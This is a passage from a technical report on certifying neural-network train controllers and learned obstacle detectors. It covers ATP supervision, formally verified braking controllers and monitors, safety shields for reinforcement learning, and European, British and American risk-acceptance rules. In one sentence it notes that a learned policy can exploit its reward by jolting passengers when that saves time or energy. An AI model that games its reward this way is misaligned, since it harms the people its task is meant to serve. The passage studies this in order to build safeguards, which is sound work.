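Wrong data would endanger a train with a readable ATO in the same way. Drivers and controllers may respond differently to the conditions, however. A driver who feels the wheels slip can brake earlier at the next station. A network will do this only if its inputs show the slipping and its training included slippery rails. Engineers can test for that in a simulator without knowing the reasons for individual commands.

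### Harm below the speed limit

A train can keep to every speed limit and still injure people. Suppose a metro train is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the network commands braking at 0.8. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) gives 200 milliseconds as the usual control cycle. If the motors and brakes follow the command within one cycle, the acceleration changes by 1.8 metres per second squared in that time. This is a jerk of 9 metres per second cubed, and standing passengers may fall. The ATP would not intervene, because the train is slowing down.

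Zhao trained a neural network to drive metro trains and discouraged such jolts only through the reward, deducting ten points whenever the acceleration changed by more than a set amount. A penalty makes jolts less common, but the network can still learn to jolt the train where this saves enough time or energy. A limiter between the network and the motors is safer. If it allows a jerk of at most 1 metre per second cubed, the change in the example takes 1.8 seconds. The ATP's emergency brake has to bypass the limiter, because braking that built up more slowly would need more than the 379 metres.

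Stopping in the wrong place is another hazard that ATP leaves to other systems. A train that stops four metres past its mark may still be well within its movement authority, but its doors won't line up with the platform doors or, on an older line, the front door may open beyond the end of the platform. A separate interlock can keep the doors closed until its own position reading confirms that the train is in the right place, so that the network's mistake causes only delay and annoyance.

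Long freight trains are harder to protect. Their air brakes act first near the locomotive and later at the rear, because the pressure change takes time to travel along the brake pipe. Until the rear brakes act, the rear wagons push against the front ones. These forces can break a coupling or derail a wagon even at a speed the ATP allows. *Railway Virtual Coupling* recommends a transition between traction and braking to soften these impacts. It also recommends that controllers for systems as large as trains act less often, for example once every two seconds. A network that changes its command five times a second may suit a metro but be a poor choice for a heavy freight train.

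A simple limiter gives less protection here, because the forces between wagons depend on their loads, their order and the slope under each one. Engineers therefore need to study how the whole policy behaves with many different trains. DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* describes trials of ATO at GoA 2 on a heavily loaded freight train between Sion and Sierre in Switzerland. Deficiencies in the automatic control raised safety concerns, and the test drivers intervened. The locomotive had ETCS, but its speed supervision was evidently not enough to make the drivers trust the ATO.

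### Proving a limit for every command

The calculation of 379 metres applies to one speed and a level track. To show that a train never passes the end of its authority on any permitted track, engineers need a proof that covers every combination of speed, slope and command. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) produced one for American freight trains in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*. Their model includes slopes, curves, air resistance and the slow build-up of air-brake force.

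The controller in the proof works in cycles. At the start of each cycle, it calculates how far the train could travel if it accelerated as hard as possible until the next cycle and then braked to a stop. If the remaining track is longer than this distance, the controller may give any command between full braking and full traction. Otherwise it must brake. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted commands, so it holds whether a human driver, a formula or a neural network makes the choice.

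The simplest version of the distance is

*D* = *vT* + ½(*A* + *m*)*T*² + (*v* + (*A* + *m*)*T*)² / 2(*b* − *m*)

where *m* is the extra acceleration on the steepest permitted downhill slope and *T* is now the length of the cycle. With *m* at zero and the figures used above, it also gives 379 metres.

Kabra and colleagues prove by induction that, after any number of cycles, the remaining track is at least as long as the train's braking distance at its current speed. This condition is true when the journey begins, and they show that if it is true at the start of a cycle, it is still true at the end. If the train brakes, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining track. If it accelerates, the check at the start of the cycle ensures that enough track will remain even in the worst case. They carried out the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each logical step.

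A proof that assumes the steepest slope makes trains brake too early almost everywhere else. Kabra and colleagues therefore derived shorter braking distances from the slope at the train's position, the rate at which slopes can change and how the air brakes build up force. They compared the improved controller with an existing braking algorithm by simulating a loaded train of about 11,000 US tons entering a dip at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h).

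| Controller | Where the train stopped |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety margin | 616 m before the end of its authority |
| Existing algorithm without the margin | 3 m past the end |
| Verified controller | 101 m before the end |

The industry aims to stop trains no more than about 300 metres short, but the existing algorithm stopped them much further short than that. The proof made it safe to leave out an added margin that was reducing the railway's capacity.

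Kabra and colleagues also turned the proof into a monitor that runs alongside an unverified controller. It calculates a number for each command, and a positive number means the proof still applies to the train. In the simulated run that ended 3 metres too far, the monitor warned while there was still time to stop. A railway could attach the same kind of monitor to a neural network.

The proof assumes that the locomotive is strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope. In a simulated case where it was too weak, a stationary train on a 3 per cent slope began to roll before the air brakes took hold. The proof also assumes correct slope data and a braking rate that the train can achieve, so leaves on the rail would invalidate its guarantee, as they do the 379-metre figure. Finally, the proof uses exact numbers, whereas a computer on a train rounds them. Kabra and colleagues leave accounting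 for this rounding to future work. A more readable driving policy would not solve any of these problems.

### Correcting the network before the ATP has to

Braking algorithms of the kind Kabra and colleagues tested bring the train to a complete stop once they engage, so it is better to correct a bad command before they need to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a shield that checks each action a learned policy chooses against formal rules and replaces any that would break them. The shield needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, the rules and a simplified model of the surroundings.

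Zhao applied the method to metro trains. In a simple example with a limit of 120 km/h, the rules keep the speed below 119 km/h. They also forbid changing from traction to braking without coasting in between, so a shield can prevent some of the jolts that ATP ignores. When the network proposes a forbidden command, Zhao's program simulates the outcome of each permitted command and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. A second network then learns from the best of these corrected runs, so that it needs fewer corrections.

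Zhao tested the method in simulation on eight sections of Chengdu's Line 17, in both directions, with two learning algorithms. No train exceeded its speed limit. On one section, a network with an ordinary shield needed an average of 31 corrections per run, and the version with the second network needed none, but on another section the average fell only from 18.8 to 18.6.

In one test, Zhao replaced the network's commands with constant full traction. The shield made between 34 and 163 corrections per run. Zhao points out that such a train may still complete its journey, because the shield slows it down whenever it goes too fast. The test is good evidence for independent supervision, since hardly any policy could be worse than constant full traction. It also means that a train with a clean speed record may have a useless policy, which is why Zhao counts corrections.

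A safe speed also doesn't guarantee a usable service. On one section with a scheduled time of 86 seconds, one version of Zhao's controller took 136 seconds on average. When Zhao moved a trained network to a section it had not been trained on, it took 1,147 seconds for a run scheduled at 276. A railway would reject this controller for its timekeeping, even if its speed were proven safe.

A shield works only if engineers can specify which actions are unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* names this requirement as the method's main downside. Engineers can calculate which speeds are unsafe from the laws of motion and a map of the track, but they have no comparable formula for recognising a person on the track.

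### When the learned component looks for obstacles

ATP can supervise acceleration, but on an open line without a driver it cannot supervise obstacle detection in the same way. The movement authority means that no other train is in the way, but it contains no information about a fallen tree or a child. For a train travelling at 22 metres per second to stop in time, the detector has to recognise the child from at least 379 metres away. If it wrongly reports a clear track, ATP lets the train carry on.

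Allowing for the acceleration policy's worst output, full traction, takes 44 metres. The same approach is impractical for the detector, whose worst output is "clear" when someone is on the track. The train would have to run as though someone might always be there, so it would hardly leave the platform. The railway therefore has to find out whether the detector's answer is right, and a checker that could do this reliably would itself have to detect people on the track.

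*How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), by the French safety software company CLEARSY, proposes a way around this. A learned model examines camera images and proposes, for example, that the track is clear. An independent controller then checks the proposal against rules about the track's geometry, such as its gauge, its curvature and whether the rails are parallel. CLEARSY concludes that safety relies solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify the model's inner workings. The company built a proof of concept for the International Union of Railways with U-Net, a type of network that labels the pixels of an image. It calls the result reliable but gives no error rates.

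Geometric rules should work well for some errors in finding the track, but they are less convincing as a way to show that nobody is on it. If the model mistakes a drainage channel for the track, the two edges will probably be the wrong distance apart and the controller will reject the answer. But the rails are still parallel and at the correct gauge when a child is standing between them. To catch a model that has missed the child, the controller needs another rule that the child's presence would break, and CLEARSY's summary doesn't describe one.

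The ordinary methods for proving software safe also work poorly here, as *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains. An assessor normally traces each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but nobody can point to the weights that fulfil "recognise a person in the rain". Assessors also measure how much of the code the tests have run. In a neural network, a single randomly chosen image can run most of it, because every image passes through much the same calculations. The measurement therefore reveals almost nothing about what the tests have missed.

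Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the scope of use into many small situations, each with its own requirement and tests. An example might be a person at a level crossing at dusk. Engineers could also use explanation methods to identify the parts of the network that contribute to each result. Thomas and Conrad expect this to restore some of the lost traceability, but doubt that a single learned component can reach the dependability that most safety-critical uses need. The rest has to come from the surrounding system, for example from a second detector of a different type or comparison with a map.

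### The safety argument of safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project worked out such an argument for its driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad describe the five parts of its strategy. Developers follow procedures designed for learned perception, and the train carries several different means of detection. The developers must also understand well enough why the detector responds as it does, and test it with real and simulated data. In service, the system monitors itself, for example by checking whether an image differs too much from its training images.

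Under ATP, an assessor can ignore what causes the acceleration policy's commands because the stopping distance covers every command. A detector has no such limit, so the main difference is that what causes its outputs becomes part of the evidence. Suppose it recognises people in all the test images, but only because they wear the orange vests of track workers. It may then miss a child in a grey coat, and examining what it responds to could reveal this before the train runs. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) accordingly lists explainability among the properties the project investigated, alongside data quality, robustness and uncertainty.

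The safe.trAIn project considered a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. The detector may therefore miss an obstacle in one of every hundred cases where it is needed. This target is difficult to compare with the performance of human drivers. Thomas and Conrad cite work by Lahneche and colleagues which found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. That figure depends on how early a driver can spot the obstacle and react, and on whether the train can still stop. A train whose detector had a miss rate of 1 per cent would also hit many of the obstacles the detector recognised, because some appear too close to the train. Thomas and Conrad note that other analyses have arrived at partly different safety targets.

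The project ended in March 2025. Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led work on the safety case, reports that its researchers set out the argument as a diagram linking each claim to its evidence. They started from a catalogue of known weaknesses of learned systems and chose measurements for each. They also developed PROWL, a method for detecting objects outside the approved scope of use, which needs no labelled examples of them. According to DIN's final report (2025), the partners built a virtual test field to try the detector in realistic situations and wrote two specifications for AI in rail transport.

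Germany's technical inspection companies, the TÜVs, took part and prepared a conceptual assessment, which is useful evidence that the argument makes sense to the kind of people who would have to judge it. Approving a particular detector on a particular train would require much more than assessing a concept, and Fraunhofer IKS presents the results as a basis for future systems.

### A controller with learned parts only where it needs them

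In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska asked whether a train with nobody on board could run on Europe's existing open lines and still pass a safety assessment. As a thought experiment, they designed a whole controller and examined it against UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

Their main rule is to keep learned and conventional software strictly apart. A conventional program, the kernel, performs the ATP's duties and makes all decisions about safety braking. In safety-critical functions, learned software is limited to interpreting the surroundings. It detects obstacles, reads signals, refines the estimate of the train's position and monitors passengers getting on and off. The ATO may use AI to save energy, because the kernel supervises it. The design therefore allows an opaque acceleration policy without further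 justification of its individual commands.

When the detector reports an obstacle, the kernel follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train to give the obstacle time to move off the track. If the obstacle stays there, the kernel stops the train with its normal brakes. If the obstacle is too close for that, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. Engineers can prove by ordinary methods that this part works correctly, provided the detector's report is correct.

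To make its reports more dependable, each detector has two channels. The channels may use two networks with different structures and training data, a network and a conventional image-processing program, or a camera and a radar. A simple voting program compares their results. If both channels report an obstacle but disagree about the distance, the program passes on the shorter one. If they continue to disagree about whether anything is there, the program reports a failure and the kernel switches to a more restricted mode. The train then runs more slowly, or a person takes over remotely or boards it. Haxthausen and colleagues would combine several such pairs and let the kernel decide by a further vote.

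The strength of this arrangement depends on whether the channels fail independently. If each misses 1 per cent of obstacles and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But if half of each channel's misses occur in the same situations, such as when a person in dark clothes is on the track at dusk, both will miss about one obstacle in 200, fifty times as many. The two channels may still agree almost all the time in tests, since most obstacles are easy for both to detect.

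The three researchers want to use explanation methods to check this. If one channel recognises a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, a shadow over the wheels should not mislead both. The researchers also require evidence that a network reached its correct answers for the right reasons. Such a check needs explanations faithful to the network, so the weaknesses of the explanation methods described earlier become a safety problem for the detector.

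Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that assessors could certify such a controller for freight trains, metros and trams. They excluded high-speed trains because they knew of no obstacle detector that worked reliably above 120 km/h. Their conclusion applies to a design on paper, and they had not yet quantified the risk.

They also left out one of the driver's tasks from their assessment. An experienced driver may notice from an unusual sound or movement that a rail has broken or that something is wrong with the train. Microphones and temperature sensors can pick up some of the same signs. But the researchers could not say how well a machine would have to detect these faults, or how to test it, because nobody has measured how much the driver's experience contributes to safety.

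## How railway standards decide what is safe enough

No train is free of risk, so a railway that automates some of the driver's work must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. On main lines in the European Union, it must use the common method set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The regulation generally does not apply to metros.

The company that proposes a change, usually a railway or a manufacturer, first judges whether the change is significant. It considers how new and complex the change is, and the worst credible result of a failure, allowing for safety barriers outside the changed system. It also considers whether it could monitor and reverse the change, and whether several small changes have added up to a large one.

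These criteria conflict for a neural network in the ATO. The network is new and complex, which suggests a significant change, but the ATP limits the worst result and the railway could reload the old software. If the company decides that the change is not significant, it only has to record its reasons. Otherwise, it must identify the hazards and show that it controls each of them, and an independent assessment body checks the work.

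### Three ways to accept a risk

The company can justify the risk from a hazard by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The assessment body may not dictate which method the company uses.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. It must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry, or the company must justify it to the assessment body. If the company follows such a code, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. This works well for familiar equipment such as door interlocks, but Thomas and Conrad found no universal code for safety-critical learned systems in the railway industry or any other.

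For a comparison, the company needs a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still win approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. For a neural acceleration policy, the obvious reference is the feedback controller it replaces, on the same line and under the same ATP. The company would still have to show that the new controller is at least as safe where the two differ. It could compare how often each triggers the ATP, jolts passengers or misses the stopping point.

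An obstacle detector has no such predecessor. Driverless metros are a limited reference because they run on protected tracks. Thomas and Conrad conclude that only some of the metros' safety objectives carry over to an open line.

Explicit risk estimation is for hazards that neither of the other methods covers. The company estimates how often a hazard will lead to harm and how severe the harm will be. The estimate must account for every mode of operation, and minor changes in its assumptions must not produce very different requirements.

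An estimate of this kind can also narrow what a learned system has to get right. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from France's railway safety authority, the Établissement Public de Sécurité Ferroviaire (EPSF), gives an example. A detector reports a clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train makes the same emergency stop for any of the four solid obstacles. If the detector reports smoke, the train accelerates to the speed limit, because it could catch fire if it stopped beside a blaze.

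Mistaking a tree for a rock does no harm here, since the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The safety argument therefore depends on how accurate the detector is when it reports "clear" or "smoke", and its average accuracy over all six answers is of little use.

### Design targets per operating hour

In 2015, the European Commission added two numerical targets for electronic systems to the regulation. Which one applies depends on the most credible unsafe result of a failure. A catastrophic accident typically affects many people and kills several. If a function's failure could directly cause one, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

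A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, runs five million hours a year in total. A function with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about once in 200 years, compared with about once every two years at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

In the regulation, "directly" means that the accident could follow without any additional failure. This matters for the acceleration policy because, if the ATO wrongly commands full traction near the end of the movement authority, a collision follows only if the ATP fails as well. The company may then use a less demanding target for the ATO, provided it shows that the ATP keeps the overall level of safety the same.

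If the ATP fails in one intervention out of a million and the ATO triggers it once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target for a catastrophic accident. If a network triggers it every hour instead, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times too high.

A detector on an open line has no such barrier behind it, so its failure can lead directly to a death. The railway can convert the safe.trAIn project's target of a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand into an hourly rate only if it knows how often trains need the detector. If a train meets a person it could avoid hitting once in every 100,000 hours, missing 1 per cent of them gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. On a line with ten times as many trespassers, the same detector's rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour.

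The two targets can vary by case. A member state may ask for a stricter one through a formally notified national rule if it needs this to maintain its existing level of safety. Under point 2.5.11 of the regulation's first annex, the company may use a less strict target for a specific hazard if it can demonstrate that this would maintain the existing level of safety in that member state. EPSF concludes that a railway must, at the very minimum, keep safety from getting worse.

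### Holding risk steady or reducing it further

French railways call this minimum GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". EPSF traces it to European law and to French decrees of 2019 and 2022. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, names two 2016 EU directives as the European basis, one on interoperability and one on railway safety.

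For example, suppose that drivers fail to prevent a collision with a car stuck on a level crossing twice in 10⁷ train hours, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Under GAME, a system that replaces the drivers may fail at most that often. For the fleet described above, this would be one collision a year.

If the collision typically kills one or two people, the European design target is 10⁻⁷, twice as strict as the drivers' record. If the collision could derail a full train and kill many, the target is 10⁻⁹, 200 times as strict as that record. In either case, the company could ask under point 2.5.11 to use 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead, because that would keep the existing level of safety.

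The rate has to cover failures in everything that replaces the driver. If engineers reserve a tenth of it, 2 × 10⁻⁸, for faulty computers and connections, 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ remains for obstacles the detector misses. Suppose the drivers' two failures occurred among 40 occasions when timely braking would have prevented a collision. The drivers then failed on 5 per cent of those occasions, and the detector is allowed to miss 1.8 in 40, or 4.5 per cent.

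British railways follow a different principle, which is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Even if an automated train is as safe as a human driver, the railway must adopt any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose fitting thermal cameras to a fleet would halve the remaining collisions, preventing ten over twenty years. If each collision costs £4 million, including a value for the lives lost, the cameras are worth £40 million. At £20,000 per train they would cost £20 million, and the railway would have to fit them. At £50,000 per train they would cost somewhat more than they are worth, but probably not grossly more, so the railway would be unwise to refuse. At £1 million per train they would cost 25 times what they are worth, and the railway could reasonably leave them out.

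Under a related rule in the European regulation, a company may set a hazard aside as "broadly acceptable" if the risk is so small that no additional measure would be reasonable. This rule helps the company decide which hazards need analysis, but does not require it to look for improvements once a system has met its target.

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulates processor-based signalling and train control under Subpart H of 49 CFR Part 236. Under section 236.909, *Minimum performance standard*, a railroad must establish "with a high degree of confidence" that introducing a product will not raise risk above the previous condition. FRA's Associate Administrator for Safety independently decides whether the railroad has done so.

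In a full American assessment, the railroad adds up the costs of deaths, injuries, property damage and other losses in preventable accidents connected with the system's functions. It divides the total by train miles travelled and, on lines with passenger traffic, calculates a second figure per passenger mile. It must also test how sensitive the result is to its assumptions, including the rate of human error. If the change adds no new hazard and does not change severity or exposure, the railroad may instead use a shorter assessment to show that the mean time to a hazardous event is at least as long as before.

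The American sum allows one risk to offset another. If a new system prevented $10 million a year in collision losses but caused $2 million in injuries from hard braking, the total would fall and the system could pass. GAME also refers to overall safety, but EPSF explains that in an explicit demonstration engineers check each hazard against its own threshold, so the braking injuries would have to meet their own limit.

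| Test | What the railway compares the new system with | Result for the level crossing |
|---|---|---|
| European design target | A fixed rate for the type of accident | 10⁻⁷ per hour if the accident is critical, 10⁻⁹ if catastrophic |
| GAME | The existing level of safety | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| ALARP | The cost and benefit of further measures | About 10⁻⁷ per hour if the cameras are affordable |
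| American test | The total risk in the previous condition | No fixed rate for this hazard, but no rise in the total |

### Which driver sets the baseline

The rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is an average over all drivers. Suppose simulator tests suggest that the best driver would fail a quarter as often, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the railway takes this driver as its baseline, the overall target becomes four times as strict.

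The detector's share shrinks even more, because faulty computers and connections still take up 2 × 10⁻⁸, leaving 3 × 10⁻⁸ for missed obstacles. The detector may now miss only 0.3 out of 40, or 0.75 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent. Whether a detector passes can therefore depend on which baseline is used.

The example needs simulator tests because collisions are too rare to identify the best driver. Someone who drives 1,000 hours a year for thirty years drives 30,000 hours in total, so 10⁷ hours is about 333 careers. At least 331 of these drivers will never have such a collision. Taking their records literally would give a target of zero collisions, which no machine can meet.

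The average driver is easier to defend as a baseline than the best driver, because the machine replaces good and bad drivers alike. The legal texts also support this choice, because they refer to the existing level of safety or the previous condition. Using the best driver as the baseline can even lead to more deaths. A machine that failed at 10⁻⁷ per hour would halve the number of collisions, from one a year to one every two years, but a railway that rejected it for being worse than the best driver would still have one a year.

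There is a reasonable case for requiring automated trains to be safer than an average human driver. A poor driver endangers one train at a time, and the company can retrain the driver, whereas a faulty program may run on the whole fleet. A machine may also have abilities that no driver has, such as detecting a warm body in the dark. Under an average human baseline, the supplier gets no credit for this ability and has no reason to develop it. Under the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable), the supplier gets credit for the ability and has a reason to develop it, if the cost is reasonable.

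Measuring the average is also difficult. Thomas and Conrad criticise as simplistic the assumption that a driver makes one error every thousand hours. They also want researchers to reconsider how to use drivers as a reference, because drivers can prevent so few collisions with obstacles. When they wrote, a German working group was preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human driving performance.

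Under FRA's rules, the baseline also changes when a railroad plans faster or much more frequent trains. The railroad must then compare its new product with the safer equipment that such traffic would require. If it wants to run passenger trains at 85 miles per hour (137 km/h), the comparison must include automatic cab signals and automatic train control, even if the line has neither today. Without this rule, a railroad could use its poor existing equipment to justify a poor replacement.

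The adjustment can also make the standard easier to meet. If FRA would have let the railroad remove its old signalling anyway, the baseline is the line without that signalling. A new system could then pass even if it is less safe than the one now in use.

### Why a number needs a development process

Hardware often fails at random. A relay's contacts wear out, for example, and engineers can estimate how often by testing many relays. They can then use two relays so that one failure doesn't endanger the train.

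Software can contain mistakes, but it doesn't wear out. Suppose a programmer enters a limit of 80 km/h for a curve where it should be 50. Every train with this program will use the wrong limit at that curve, and a second computer running the same program will produce the same error. The European Commission calls this a systematic fault, meaning one inherent in a system's specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance.

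A table of component failures cannot give a rate for a fault that nobody has found. How often the wrong speed limit endangers a train depends on how many trains reach the curve. The regulation therefore also requires the company to control systematic faults through safety and quality processes that match the strictness of the numerical target. The company must also record the conditions under which the system may be used safely.

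CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) is a new edition of the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. The formal vote on it ended in March 2026. It covers the structure of the safety case, independent assessment and techniques for avoiding systematic faults, and it relates each SIL to a range of tolerable failure rates. In the 2018 edition, SIL 2 covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and SIL 3 from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷. If a single function had to meet the whole target alone in the level crossing example, it would need SIL 2 if the baseline is the average driver and SIL 3 if it is the best driver.

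A higher SIL requires a stricter process, such as one with more independent checking. This should leave fewer faults in the software, but engineers must largely judge how many fewer, because dangerous faults in good software appear too rarely to measure how often they occur.

Learned systems do not fit this scheme well. A detector that misses people in grey coats at dusk will keep missing them, so its errors are systematic, but developers measure them statistically, as a share of test images. Boucault and colleagues expect any safety demonstration for such a detector to be partly statistical, because formally proving its accuracy seems hard at present.

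A good coding process also prevents a smaller share of the possible errors in a learned model than in conventional software. EPSF explains that conventional software will produce the expected result if the rules are complete and the programmers have coded them correctly. With a learned model, the developers must also show that training found suitable values for its parameters. For example, a perfectly written training program can still produce a bad detector if the training images contain no snow.

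### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

A prescriptive standard lists what developers must do. Its requirements are fairly easy to check, and suppliers get much the same treatment. Many of the requirements preserve lessons from past failures, which a new company might otherwise have to learn for itself.

A requirement may lose its purpose when the technology changes. For example, the rule that tests must run most of the code helps engineers find faults in conventional software, but it does little for a neural network, because a test with a single image can satisfy it.

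A goal-based standard states what the developers must achieve and leaves them to argue that they have achieved it. The goal behind the rule about code might be to show that the tests would reveal dangerous behaviour anywhere in the scope of use. For a neural network, the developers could support this argument with separate tests for snow, dusk and level crossings.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to present a safety case in which evidence supports each claim. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a particular technology or a failure rate that every product must meet. Haxthausen and colleagues were able to assess their design for a driverless train against the standard, even though the design combined learned and conventional software.

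Thomas and Conrad describe another alternative to prescriptive certification, called overarching properties. Developers argue, roughly, that they have defined the right behaviour ("intent"), that the product does what they defined ("correctness"), and that anything else it does is harmless ("innocuity"). Defining the right behaviour is already a problem for a learned detector, because nobody can write down what every person on a track looks like.

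A goal-based standard lets a supplier choose its own safety arguments. The supplier will naturally choose those that favour its product, so an assessor has to notice what is missing. UL 4600's lists make this easier, but they can't replace an assessor who understands machine learning. A small safety authority may have nobody with that knowledge, and EPSF states that it has no expertise in the field.

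Railways mix the two approaches. The European regulation lets a company follow a prescriptive code for one hazard and argue from an explicit risk estimate for another. The American test sets a goal, but one form of the shorter assessment relies on procedures from an industry manual. For a train with a neural ATO, a company could likewise build the ATP to a prescriptive standard and make a separate argument about passenger comfort and accurate stopping.

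### Who writes the standards, and their work on AI

CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, publishes the main European standards for railway electronics and software. Its members are the national electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including Britain and Switzerland. One of its subcommittees drafts EN 50129, and a working group, CLC/TC 9X/WG 21, revises EN 50126, which covers reliability and safety over a system's whole life.

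CENELEC is also amending EN 50716, its standard for railway software. Members could comment on the draft until 26 June 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027. The draft adds explanations and guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, a notice from Britain's standards body, BSI, explains that the working group found it difficult to relax the existing provisions because standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage.

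EN 50716 includes AI in its table of software architecture techniques. For software of "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, the table gives no recommendation for or against it. An ATO that relies on the ATP for safety could fall into this grade, so the standard does not necessarily prevent the use of a neural acceleration policy. The amendment is meant to acknowledge the potential of AI in functions that are not safety-critical.

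The prospects for a learned detector are much worse. The draft lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those under development. They must ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify trained software whose structure they cannot analyse, check that the network has learned the correct function, and deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead the network. According to the draft, conventional methods are likely to remain necessary, along with additional ones for the training process and its result.

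General work on AI in safety functions is somewhat more advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI that all apply to trains. AI may perform a safety function, as in a learned obstacle detector. A conventional safety function may protect equipment that AI controls, as ATP does for a neural ATO. Developers may also use AI as a tool, such as to draft test cases. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes risks and methods but contains no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet.

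Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to contain them. BSI says that existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. A railway supplier would therefore still have to follow EN 50129 or EN 50716 where they apply. Part 3, which contains worked applications, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026.

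Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the safe.trAIn project, that there were no standards or established processes for developing AI-based perception and no rules for assessing it. The project partners used the classification in TR 5469 and helped to write DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which specifies how to describe the scope of use of an automated train.

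Car makers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*), which sets out a framework for AI safety over the whole life of a vehicle system, from the first safety requirements and the training data to the evidence for the final safety argument. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt such work in the coming years. Railways can't simply reuse a detector designed for cars, however, because a train needs several hundred metres to stop and can't steer around a child.

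## What a safety record can and cannot show

Railway standards so far offer little guidance on learned systems, so a supplier may point to operating experience instead. Suppose its neural network has driven trains for ten million hours without hurting anyone. Such a record is attractive for an opaque controller because people can count accidents without understanding the software. How much it proves depends on the number of hours, the safety target, and how closely past conditions match future ones.

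### How many hours a target takes

A network with frozen weights always gives the same command for the same inputs, but it can still have a failure rate because the conditions it meets vary randomly. If a fault appears only when a late train is on a steep slope with wet rails, failures will occur at irregular times because those conditions do. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) uses a theorem about rare events to show that the failures of such software approximately follow a Poisson process. This means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate, as long as the software and its surroundings stay the same.

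If the dangerous failure rate is *r* per hour, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, engineers look for the *T* at which a system that only just missed the target would have a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3/*r*

For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, *T* is 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, reaches that total in five years. For 10⁻⁹, the European design target for failures that could directly cause a catastrophe, the fleet needs three billion hours, or 500 years.

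The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were 10⁻⁷ or higher, a clean record of this length would turn up at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this network has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the network was, before it ran, to meet the target.

The safe.trAIn project's target for an obstacle detector is a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand. Proving it takes only 299 successes in a row, because a detector that misses 1 per cent of obstacles has just a 5 per cent chance of recognising that many without a miss. But if a train runs for an average of 100,000 hours between encounters with a person it could avoid hitting, as in the earlier example, the fleet needs about 30 million hours to collect 299 such encounters. Engineers can stage them on a test track in far less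 time, but they then choose the clothes, the weather and the light, and the result holds only for the mix they chose.

### What one failure changes

Suppose the fleet has one dangerous failure during its 30 million hours. The engineers now have to calculate how likely a system with rate *r* is to have at most one:

e^(−*rT*)(1 + *rT*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 4.7/*T*

One failure raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, in this case from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Bringing the bound back down to 10⁻⁷ requires about 47 million fleet hours in total with no second failure, which takes nearly three more years.

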